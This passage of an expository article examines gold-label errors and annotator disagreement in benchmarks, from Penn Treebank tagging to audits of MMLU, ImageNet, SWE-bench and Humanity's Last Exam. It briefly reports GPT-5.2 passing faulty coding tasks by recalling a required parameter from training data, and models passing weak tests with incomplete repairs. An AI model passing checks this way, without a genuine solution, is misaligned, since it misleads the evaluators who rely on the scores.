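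Plank and colleagues had annotators with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, tweets and transcribed speech, using 12 broad tags and no guidelines for hard cases. The annotators disagreed about the same kinds of words in all three kinds of text, such as "social" in "social media" (adjective or noun). Three linguists with doctorates then examined identical phrases in section 00 that had conflicting tags, and found that only about 20% of the conflicts were real errors. Nine members of linguistics faculties also chose their preferred analyses for ten hard examples, and agreed unanimously on two.

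The two sets of results are compatible, since linguists could mostly agree when they share conventions and still disagree in predictable places when they don't. Predictable disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no answer, because people can make the same mistake in the same place. The doctoral linguists judged only whether a tag was plausible, and Plank and colleagues don't claim that the competing analyses are equally good. The faculty vote is more direct evidence of open questions, though it covers only ten examples chosen for their difficulty.

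### The cost per sentence

Suppose that 2% of tokens could correctly take either of two tags, and the gold label for each is chosen at random from the two. A tagger that makes no mistakes will still mismatch the gold label on half of these tokens, or 1% of all tokens, whichever tag it assigns, so its token accuracy is 99%. Under the compounding rule, it matches every gold label in about 79% of 24-token sentences (0.99²⁴). The other 21% count as failures even though the tagger made no mistakes in them.

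If the gold labels favour one option, the tagger's preference matters a great deal. The table gives the sentence accuracy of two faultless taggers, one that always picks the option more common in the gold labels and one that always picks the other:

| Gold labels on open tokens | Tagger with the common option | Tagger with the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly at random | 79% | 79% |
| Split 65 to 10, as for "worth" | 94% | 66% |
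| Always the same option | 100% | 62% |

Making the gold labels consistent raises the first tagger's score and lowers the second's, so the gap between two equally good taggers grows from zero to 38 points. The effect would be smaller if the tokens with more than one defensible label were clustered in the same sentences, as is also true of errors in the gold labels.

### One fixed tag

"One" in "one of the best reasons" could be a numeral or something closer to a noun or pronoun, and annotators have handled it differently. Santorini tells annotators to tag it as a cardinal number even when it doesn't clearly have that sense. Voutilainen and Järvinen decided that the difference between numeral and pronoun disappears before "of", as in "one of the busiest times", and accepted both labels.

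Santorini's solution, a fixed convention, takes little work and is compatible with ordinary scoring. It also helps people who use the treebank for other purposes, such as a linguist who wants to find every "worth" before a price under one tag. New tagging projects still work this way. The annotators of *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026), a corpus of Marathi, discussed disputed tags as a group and adopted the majority's choice. A final check flagged tokens whose tag differed from the usual one for the same word form in clear contexts.

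Systems that don't know the annotation convention, such as language models working from brief instructions, can be marked wrong for choosing a defensible label. Putting the whole annotation manual in the prompt would help only with cases the manual covers. Settling one disputed token by vote doesn't provide a rule for labeling others.

Removing difficult sentences avoids having to choose between labels but can discard much of the test set. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* dropped every sentence containing a token that annotators had marked as foreign or unclassifiable. If 2% of tokens had more than one defensible label, dropping every sentence that contained one would remove 38% of 24-token sentences from a test. Excluding only those tokens from scoring would keep the sentences.

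### Several accepted tags

Accepted-set scoring counts any label that annotators consider reasonable as correct. Both faultless taggers in the table would then score 100%. Each answer still counts as right or wrong, so token and sentence accuracy keep their ordinary meaning. This method also suits photographs that show several objects.

The method requires a record of which labels annotators found acceptable, which most benchmarks lack. An annotator who left "publishing" as a gerund may have thought the noun tag equally good or plainly wrong, but the published label is the same either way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter when choosing a language model to judge other models' output. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected by their agreement with people's single choices performed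 up to 31% worse than judges selected using sets of acceptable ratings.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives an example using five older models and a collection of online comments. Raters could call a comment toxic, or put it in a category that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data don't show how many raters who chose the combined category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values. Assuming none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the raters on whether to keep or remove a comment in 61% of cases, and Mistral Small in 6%. Assuming 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. The raters' single choices were therefore not enough to determine which model was better.

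In the same example, accepted-set scoring never selected a model more than 20 points below the best of the five. Each of the four other measures selected a model at least 55 points below the best for at least one value. This result comes from one dataset, with accepted sets that were assumed rather than observed, but it supports asking annotators for every label they would accept. Offering "both" as an option would also work. The Penn annotators already had that option in the double tag, so getting people to use it may be harder than providing it.

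If a set of accepted tags includes every tag that any annotator chose, it also includes the annotators' mistakes, and a tagger that repeats a mistake gets full credit. About a fifth of the conflicting tags that Plank and colleagues examined were errors. Disagreements in other tasks also include a minority of errors. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) breaks down 300 labels for unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast, and attributes 11% to annotation error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets of people's preferences between model answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors.

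Requiring more than one vote reduces this risk. Suppose three annotators independently accept a particular wrong tag 2% of the time. At least one accepts it in 5.9% of cases, but at least two do so in only 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because annotators' mistakes tend to fall on the same tokens, as the Penn experiment showed. A stricter threshold can also exclude a defensible tag that few annotators prefer, especially if each annotator may give only one tag.

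The acceptable label for one word in a sentence can depend on the label chosen for another. In "We were pleased with the report", an example from Voutilainen and Järvinen, "were" can be a main verb followed by the adjective "pleased", or an auxiliary followed by the main verb "pleased". If a benchmark accepts both labels for each word separately, it also accepts "were" as an auxiliary with "pleased" as an adjective, which fits neither reading. To measure sentence accuracy, the benchmark should therefore list the acceptable combinations of labels. It could also report accuracy against one fixed convention beside accuracy against the accepted labels, to show how much of a system's apparent error depends on the convention.

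### Scoring against a distribution

An accepted set treats two tags equally even if nine annotators in ten prefer one of them. Distribution scoring keeps these proportions and compares them with the probabilities a system assigns to each label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for moving evaluation beyond a single gold label in this way. The case is strongest where a system should predict people's varied reactions, as with irony or offensiveness.

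*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored systems only by such methods. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between the system's probability for each label and the share of annotators who chose it. If annotators split evenly between gerund and noun for "publishing", a tagger that gives each tag 50% has a distance of 0, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has a distance of 0.8. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy, an older measure with several counterintuitive properties. For example, even a perfect prediction scores above zero when annotators disagree.

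A second part of the competition asked systems to predict each annotator's own labels. A tagger trained this way on the Penn Treebank could use the annotator habits that Ratnaparkhi found for "about". But individual choices were hard to predict. On irony in nine languages, only the winning system had a significantly lower error rate than always giving the most frequent label (28.9% against 31.6%). Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well systems would predict a new person's choices.

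Estimating a label distribution accurately takes many labels per item. If annotators are evenly split on a token, the measured share choosing each label has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons between systems more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, which raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

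The judgments in those datasets are more subjective than grammatical ones, so tagging would probably need fewer labels per token. Collecting 100 tags for each of the 130,000 tokens in the Penn test sections would take over 4,000 hours at the original annotators' speed. If only the 2% of tokens whose label is open needed them, the total would fall from 13 million labels to 260,000, but someone would first have to find those tokens.

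Real errors affect this method too. If 5% of annotators mistag a word through carelessness, a system must give the wrong tag a probability of 5% to get a perfect score, so a system that is certain of the right tag loses points. Language models may be at a particular disadvantage because their training favours predicting the majority label, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out.

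*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these measures test whether a system's probabilities match people's choices, not whether its decisions are good. A parser that accepts one tag per word uses only the tagger's final choice. For "publishing", a tagger that gives the noun 51% and the gerund 49% sends the parser the same tag as a tagger that is certain of the noun, even though their distances from an even split are 0.02 and 1.

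## Finding gold errors and estimating how many there are

The earlier calculations mostly assumed gold error rates of 1% to 3%, because nobody has counted every wrong tag in the Penn Treebank. Rereading all 1.2 million *Wall Street Journal* tokens at the original annotators' speed would take about 400 hours and would probably repeat many of their oversights. Researchers therefore use programs to flag suspicious labels for people to check. These searches find many real errors, but their count can be far below the true total.

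### Identical wording with different tags

Dickinson and Meurers, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, searched the treebank for inconsistent tags. One sentence about the newspaper's "centennial year" occurs 14 times in the corpus, with "centennial" tagged as a noun ten times and as an adjective four times. Since the wording is identical, the tag should be the same each time, and the guidelines require a noun.

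Their program first lists every word that has more than one tag somewhere in the corpus. It then extends each occurrence by one word to the left or right and keeps the longer sequences that still occur at least twice with different tags. It repeats this step until no sequence qualifies. The sequences it finds are called variation n-grams, where an n-gram is a sequence of n words. The longest one in the *Wall Street Journal* text is 224 words long and occurs twice, with different tags on ten of its words.

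When a word is tagged differently in two occurrences of the same sequence, both tags can be right. For example, "joined" begins a 37-word sequence that follows "has" in one place but not in another, so it is a past participle in the first and a past tense in the second. Dickinson and Meurers therefore distrust variation at the edge of a sequence, where the correct tag may depend on the adjacent word outside it. They checked 2,495 cases of variation in sequences of at least six words and found that 2,436 (97.6%) were errors. Of the 59 exceptions, 57 were at an edge.

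Correcting these cases changed 4,417 tags, about 0.3% of the corpus. That total excludes 140 cases in which the tags should match but the guidelines don't make clear which tag is right. For example, "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" is tagged as a singular proper noun 42 times and as a plural one 30 times.

*From detecting errors to automatically correcting them* also used shorter sequences but ignored words at the edges. This search found 7,141 cases of variation, an estimated 92.8% of which were errors. But each case covers several tokens, and many of those tokens are tagged correctly. Dickinson drew 300 of the 21,575 flagged tokens at random, removed their tags and chose new ones from the guidelines. The original tag was correct for 201. If a third of all flagged tokens are wrong, they include about 7,100 gold errors (6,000 to 8,300, allowing for sampling error), or nearly 0.6% of the corpus.

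The method needs repeated wording, such as the standard announcements and market reports in newspapers. Loftsson (2009) reports in *Correcting a PoS-tagged corpus using three complementary methods* that it found only 254 errors in an Icelandic corpus of 590,297 tokens. Boyd, Dickinson and Meurers found more errors by comparing sequences of part-of-speech tags instead of repeated words.

Variation n-grams also miss any mistake that annotators made every time a phrase occurred. Rules taken from the guidelines can find some of these mistakes. One such rule is that hyphenated modifiers, such as "stock-index" in "stock-index futures", should be tagged as adjectives. Dickinson and Meurers found 2,466 hyphenated words tagged as nouns before another noun, and most of these tags break the rule.

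### Cross-checking with a trained tagger

In cross-checking, researchers train a tagger on part of a corpus, run it on the rest, and review the tokens where its tag differs from the gold label. They can check the whole corpus by dividing it into, say, ten parts and holding out each part in turn. *The Detection of Inconsistency in Manually Tagged Text* (van Halteren, 2000) used this method on a sample of the British National Corpus. A tagger learns the regular patterns in a text, so a mismatch may show where an annotator departed from them, but more often the tagger is wrong. In a random sample of 660 mismatches in that study, the tagger was right and the gold label wrong in only 84 (13%).

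The tagger should not train on the labels it will check, because it may memorise the wrong ones. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, compared 18 methods for finding label errors on nine datasets with known errors, and cross-checking was among the best. When they trained and tested on the same text, the share of errors it found fell by 17 to 82 percentage points on eight of the nine.

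Using several taggers narrows the search. Loftsson ran five on the Icelandic corpus and reviewed the 5,317 tokens where all five agreed on a tag that differed from the gold label. The gold label was wrong on 883 of them. He also used a parser to look for words that should agree in case, number or gender but didn't, and found 448 errors that way. Together with the variation n-grams, these methods found 1,334 different errors, or 0.23% of the corpus. At least 60% of the errors found by each method were missed by both others.

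The overlap between methods gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Loftsson's percentages imply that the parser found 162, or 18%, of the 883 errors that the five taggers found. If it also found 18% of all the errors in the corpus, there were about 2,440, and the three searches together found a little over half of them. The real total may be higher, because some errors are easy for both methods to find and others are hard for both.

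Cross-checking is especially poor at finding errors that follow a pattern, because the trained system learns to repeat them. Klie and colleagues examined 293 known errors in CoNLL-2003, the set of news articles with labelled names. Cross-checking found nearly all of the 50 easiest but almost none of the 165 hardest. About three quarters of the hardest were inconsistencies, mostly sports teams that annotators sometimes labelled as locations and sometimes as organisations.

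Only one method found a majority of the clear mistakes among the hardest errors. It was a version of the search that Reiss and colleagues had originally used to find the errors. Errors that their search missed are mostly absent from the list, so the comparison favours methods that resemble it.

### Review by language models

Language models can flag suspicious labels without training on the benchmark, which makes them less likely to have learned its annotators' habits. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined the judgments of four models on 640 examples from four datasets. Each label recorded whether a short text was consistent with its source. Two of the paper's authors judged the examples on which the models and the label disagreed, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They found 84 wrong labels, 13% of the 640. When the models were more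 than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was wrong over two thirds of the time.

FOLIO and MALLS have a larger share of wrong labels. These two benchmarks pair English text with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The gold formula reverses the condition, so it means every relaxing vacation includes both.

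Two reviewers with training in logic checked every item in one part of each benchmark. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. They judged 117 of 275 FOLIO formulas (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS formulas wrong. They also marked the English as ambiguous in 49 FOLIO items and 51 MALLS items. The MALLS items were the first 100 in the test set rather than a random sample, so the error rate may differ in the remaining 900.

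Brunello and colleagues then tested how much of this work a language model could have saved. The model labels each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and writes a replacement for those it labels incorrect or uncertain. A person reviews the uncertain formulas first, then the incorrect ones, then the correct ones. In a simulation with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, 90% of the formulas were right after the reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. In random order, the reviewer would have had to check 76% of either dataset.

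Much of this saving comes from unchecked replacements by the model. Raising MALLS from 58 correct formulas to 90 means repairing 32, but a reviewer who looks at five items can repair at most five, so the model's replacements must account for the rest. Using them unchecked may be acceptable for training data, but in a test set it would turn one model's answers into gold labels and favour similar models. If a person had to approve every change, reaching 90% would require reviewing at least a third of the items in either benchmark, even if the model put all the wrong ones first.

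Language models can be more accurate than a group of annotators. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people and more than 40 model configurations judged whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right on 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for the people's majority vote. But people's reasoning on the disputed passages revealed inconsistencies in the categories, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

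### Errors that a review of mismatches misses

Reviewing only mismatches misses every gold error the system repeated. For the hypothetical tagger from the accuracy model, even a reviewer who made no mistakes would find only 1,800 of the 3,000 gold errors and estimate the gold error rate at 1.8% instead of 3%.

Correcting only those 1,800 errors would also favour the tagger used for the search. Suppose a second tagger is equally accurate and repeats the same number of gold errors, but which ones it repeats is unrelated to which ones the first tagger does:

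| Labels used for scoring | Tagger used for the search | Other tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| First tagger's mismatches corrected | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| All gold errors corrected | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The partial correction gives the first tagger a 1.3-point lead over an equally good second tagger, because the first gains credit wherever it was right and the gold label was wrong, and keeps credit wherever it repeated a gold error.

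Loftsson's results may include a small effect of this kind. Taggers that had not been retrained scored 0.13 to 0.18 points higher on the corrected Icelandic corpus. These were versions of two of the five taggers, and the errors on which all five had agreed make up 0.15% of the corpus.

In the study by Nahum and colleagues, correcting the labels moved GPT-4 from third place to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. Both models had helped choose which labels the experts reviewed. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. It may have fallen because it had learned label errors, but the experts also did not review labels that the language models agreed with, so DeBERTa-v3 could not gain credit where it was right and both the label and the language models were wrong.

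Using several dissimilar systems reduces the problem. In the invented example, reviewing the mismatches of both taggers would leave only 480 gold errors undiscovered, and the two would tie again at 97.5%. Two real taggers trained on the same text would share more errors than the invented pair, while a trained tagger, a set of grammar rules and a language model working from the guidelines would probably share fewer.

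Blind adjudication prevents reviewers from favouring a source. They can see both labels without knowing where each came from, as in the Latin review, or see no label and choose their own, as in Dickinson's sample. Neither method finds errors in tokens the reviewers never see. To find those, researchers need to include a random sample of tokens on which the system and the gold label match, which also stops reviewers from assuming that something is wrong with every item.

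The two samples can be combined into an estimate of the gold error rate:

C = (share of mismatches × error rate among mismatches) + (share of matches × error rate among matches)

For the invented tagger, the first part is 3.3% × 55%, or 1.8%, and the second is 96.7% × 1.24%, or 1.2%. Reviewing 300 mismatches and 700 matches would give the total to within about 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for a simple random sample of 1,000 tokens.

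### Estimating the rate from a random sample

A simple random sample needs no search program. Suppose reviewers relabel 300 tokens drawn independently from the whole test set and find 9 gold errors. The estimated rate is 9/300, or 3%. For a rate *p* from *n* tokens, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 1% and 5%. With so few errors the formula is only approximate, and an exact calculation gives 1.4% to 5.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tokens, and reducing it to 0.5 points takes about 4,500 tokens. If reviewers find no errors in 300 tokens, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

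The margin accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels would add about three false errors to the nine real ones, raising the estimate from 3% to 4%. The estimate also depends on how reviewers count tokens with no settled answer. Dickinson could not decide on one tag for 20 of the 300 flagged tokens and accepted either. Counting all 20 as errors could have raised the share of wrong tags from 33% to 40%.

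### Sampling tokens or sentences

Reviewers have to read the whole sentence to judge one token, so it is tempting to check every token in it. But if gold errors cluster, tokens from the same sentence tell us less about the corpus than tokens from different sentences. For sentences of *n* tokens and a correlation ρ between errors in the same sentence, the margin grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

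With 24 tokens per sentence and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.2, so the margin for 300 tokens would be 2.3 points instead of 1.9.

Sampling whole sentences lets reviewers count how many contain a gold error. If 135 of 300 randomly chosen sentences do, the estimated sentence error rate is 45%, plus or minus 5.6 points. The sample contains about 7,200 tokens, so reviewers can also estimate the token error rate to within about half a point.

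Calculating the sentence rate from the sample of 300 separate tokens would be much less precise. Token rates of 1.1% and 4.9%, the ends of the simple range, correspond to sentence rates of 23% and 70% under the compounding rule. A larger sample of tokens would narrow this range but would not correct for clustering or differences in sentence length. Klie and colleagues give the number of errors per label and per text for several datasets, so we can compare the rule's predictions with actual counts:

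| Dataset | Labels per text | Labels wrong | Texts with an error, predicted | Texts with an error, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUM, part-of-speech tags | 18.6 | 5.0% | 61% | 53% |
| Tweets, part-of-speech tags | 15.8 | 11.8% | 86% | 75% |
| Forex, labelled phrases | 2.4 | 7.8% | 18% | 12% |

The prediction is too high in all three datasets, by 6 to 12 points, so it is better to count the sentences with errors when the sentences are available. In GUM, differences in sentence length explain the whole gap, because Klie and colleagues replaced labels at random and the errors therefore don't cluster. In the tweets, a label counts as wrong if two annotators disagreed on it.

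### What a benchmark report should state

A benchmark report should give the gold error rate in the unit that researchers score. FOLIO's 42.5% is a rate per item, and 73 of its 275 items are stories of about six sentences each. The other 202 are conclusions. If every faulty item had one faulty sentence, only 18% of sentences would be wrong. The report should also state the total behind each percentage. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels that record whether a conclusion follows from a story, and describe them as 8.4% of the dataset. Those labels are 8.4% of the 202 conclusions but only 6.2% of all 275 items.

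Readers also need to know how many units the reviewers checked, how they chose them, and the margin of error. If reviewers checked only labels that a system had flagged, the report should name the system and call the result a minimum. The report should describe the adjudicators' training and their connection to the benchmark or the systems. It should also state whether they saw the existing labels, how often they disagreed before discussion, and how many cases they left unresolved.

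An error estimate for the Penn Treebank's test sections might read as follows, with invented numbers: "Two linguists who had not worked on the treebank or any tagger independently relabelled 300 random sentences from sections 22 to 24 without seeing the existing tags. After discussion, they found at least one wrong gold label in 135 sentences (45%, with a margin of error of 5.6 points). Another 12 sentences had no wrong label but had at least one token whose tag the guidelines do not settle."

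## Benchmarks that score whole answers

Benchmarks for current language models usually score a whole answer as right or wrong and rarely score single tags. The answer may be a choice among four options, a filled-in form or a repaired program. The effect of wrong labels on the score therefore depends on how many labels an answer has to match.

### When label errors compound

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and a system always gives the right answer. The share of items it fails depends on the scoring:

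| What the system must do to pass an item | Items failed |
|---|---|
| Match all of 24 separately labelled parts | 52% |
| Match one label | 3% |
| Match one label in each of ten trials | 3% |

When an item has many separately labelled parts and passes only if every part matches, label errors compound across the parts as they do across the tokens in a sentence. They don't compound when each item has one label, so a label error rate of 3% is also an item error rate of 3%.

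Repeated trials compound the system's own errors but not the label's, because every trial uses the same label. Suppose a model errs at random on a share e of its attempts. Ignoring chance matches with wrong labels, the share of items on which it matches the label in all k trials is:

(1 − C)(1 − e)ᵏ

If C is 3% and e is 1%, the model passes 87.7% of items over ten trials. Its own mistakes make it fail 9.6% of the correctly labelled items, and the wrong labels make it fail 3% of all items, the same as in a single trial. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes such a benchmark, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which asks easy questions repeatedly and measures how often a model is right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

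When a question has two defensible answers and the label accepts only one, a model that gives each answer half the time matches the label in half of single trials. It matches in all ten trials of a ten-trial run only about once in a thousand runs. If 2% of questions are like this, they lower the single-trial score by one point and the score that requires all ten trials to match by about two. More trials can't raise the loss above two points.

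In coding benchmarks, a program usually has to pass a whole set of tests to complete a task, so each test acts as a separate label. If each of 20 tests had a 1.8% chance of rejecting correct programs, independently of the others, about 30% of tasks would be impossible to pass. The real figure would be lower for the same test error rate, because one developer often writes all the tests for a change and is likely to make related mistakes.

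### Records with many fields

Companies use language models to turn documents into records with fixed fields, such as a name, a date and an amount. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, measured both the share of fields that models got right and the share of documents in which they got every field right. The table compares GPT-5's results with the compounding rule:

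| Documents | Fields | Fields correct | All fields correct, predicted | All fields correct, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Messages with personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |

On financial news, the prediction is within 1.5 points of the observed figure for all five models tested. On personal data it is 10 to 16 points too low, so errors there must cluster in some documents. One likely reason is that a model that puts a value in the wrong field and leaves the right one empty makes two fields wrong with one mistake. Documents also differ in how many fields they fill, and one sample message fills only 4 of the 56.

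These scores come from data that Goh and Mueller cleaned or wrote themselves, because they found many errors in the public datasets. In one message, the gold record gives the date of an examination as someone's date of birth and marks the ordinary date as missing. A lease that runs for five years from January 1, 2009 has a gold end date of December 31, 2014, which is a year too late. Other labels are inconsistent. Louisiana is labeled a "geopolitical entity" in one text, while Texas is labeled a "location" in another.

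If 1% of gold fields were wrong and the errors were independent, 7% of the seven-field records would contain an error, but 43% of the 56-field records would. Paired errors, like the one with the examination date, would lower the second figure. The actual error rates are unknown, since Goh and Mueller give examples rather than counts. They also used leading models to help find the errors, so their corrected data may favour those models.

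### Blind review of whole utterances

A model can fail to match a long gold answer without being wrong. In *TalkTag*, Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to mark grammatical errors in stories told by young children. For example, the annotation for "Yesterday I walk to school" should add the intended word, "walked", and a code for the missing past-tense ending. The model's output counts as an exact match only if the whole annotated line matches the gold line.

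The test set has 687 utterances, of which 87 contain at least one error according to the gold annotation. The model exactly matched 58 of these 87, or 66.7%. A reviewer then compared the two annotations wherever they differed, without knowing which was the gold one. Of the 29 mismatches, the reviewer accepted both versions in 11 and preferred the model's in 3. Adding these 14 to the 58 exact matches gives 72 acceptable outputs, or 82.8%.

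The first count measures how often the model reproduced one particular answer, and the second measures how often its answer was acceptable. The gold annotation appears to have been wrong in only three of the 14 extra cases. In the other 11, the utterance had more than one defensible analysis. For example, "He walk" may lack an "-s" or an "-ed", depending on the tense of the story around it.

This review covered only mismatches, so it could only raise the score. The 82.8% also has a margin of error of about eight points because it is based on 87 utterances. On all 687 utterances, the same review raised the score from 93.6% to 97.2%. The increase is smaller because most of those utterances contain no errors to mark, and the model usually left them unchanged.

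Exact match counts an utterance as wrong if the model adds an unnecessary error code to any word, so each word gives the model another chance to fail. The need to get several codes right in the same utterance explains little of the low score, since the 87 utterances have only 98 gold codes in total.

### One label per photograph

ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50,000 photographs, each with one original label from a list of 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all of them to produce ReImageNet. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing on the class list. A third of the photographs have more than one valid label. Because each photograph has only one original label, the 12% error rate does not compound across labels.

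Volkov and colleagues scored ten systems on both sets of labels, leaving out the photographs with no valid class. Five are shown here:

| System | How it learned to classify | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | captioned images | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
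| EffNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

With the new labels, supervised systems, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points, while multimodal language models gained five to six. One photograph shows a computer mouse, a keyboard, a desk and a phone, and its original label is "computer mouse". A supervised system can learn from thousands of similar photographs which object the label usually names. A language model that answers "computer keyboard" is also right, but its answer counts as correct only under the new labels.

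Supervised systems have also learned some of the errors. In 4,150 photographs, the annotators rejected the original label but found something else on the class list. EVA-02 gave an accepted label on about 1,400 of these, yet its total rose by only about 24, so it must have lost points by repeating the rejected label on at least 1,370 others. GPT-5.4's total rose by about 2,450. At least 620 of those points came from photographs whose original label was still valid, where GPT-5.4 had given another valid label.

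The two scores are not directly comparable, because the new labels make the test easier as well as more accurate. A system can now give any of several labels, where it previously had to give one particular label. Published ImageNet scores also normally include the photographs with no valid class. Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object, to restore a test with one answer per image. The systems they tested scored about 10 to 14 points lower on these regions than on whole photographs, but cropping also changes the images, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

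The annotators could see suggestions from other models while they worked, including predictions from multimodal language models in a later checking phase. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced some decisions. If it did, part of the language models' larger gain could be due to anchoring, as in the tagging experiments.

### Wrong answers in MMLU

Audits of language-model benchmarks have found wrong reference answers, faulty tests and unclear questions. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single error rate may not show which is most common.

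MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports an audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The official answer is that both fall, but GDP stays the same because it doesn't include imports.

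This method finds a wrong official answer only when every model disagrees with it. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 official answers among the same questions, and the method flagged only 34 of them (40%). If it also found 40% of the wrong answers that the review missed, the 5,406 questions contain about 160 wrong answers, or 2.9%. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 6.49%, which covers questions with any kind of error, not just wrong answers.

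### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks taken from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether it passes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

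| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another, the tests check repairs to three problems although the description covers only one. The 64 attempts show that o3's failures on such tasks were not just bad luck, but more attempts can't show whether the model or the tests are at fault, so engineers had to read the tasks to find out.

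The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But a model can sometimes pass a faulty task if the original fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one it used a parameter that the tests required, which it had learned from the project's release notes. A coding model can therefore learn a benchmark's errors, as a tagger learns the errors in a treebank.

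OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 (27.4% of all tasks) to be broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, which may also have faults.

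Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that failed every task the engineers judged broken could score at most 65.9%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some tests are too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete repair can pass them. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Passing all of those would raise the maximum to only 75.3%, so the best model must also have passed some tasks with other faults.

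A test can also fail to check anything. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined pairs of correct and faulty programs built from older coding benchmarks, including MBPP. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 supposedly correct programs and 252 supposedly faulty ones. When Farrag ran the checks, 507 of the supposedly correct programs passed and none of the supposedly faulty ones did.

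### Unclear questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question, its answer and its written explanation, and had several models attempt each question eight times. Their own experts then made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, choosing or combining changes proposed by two independent teams. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the question depended on unstated assumptions.

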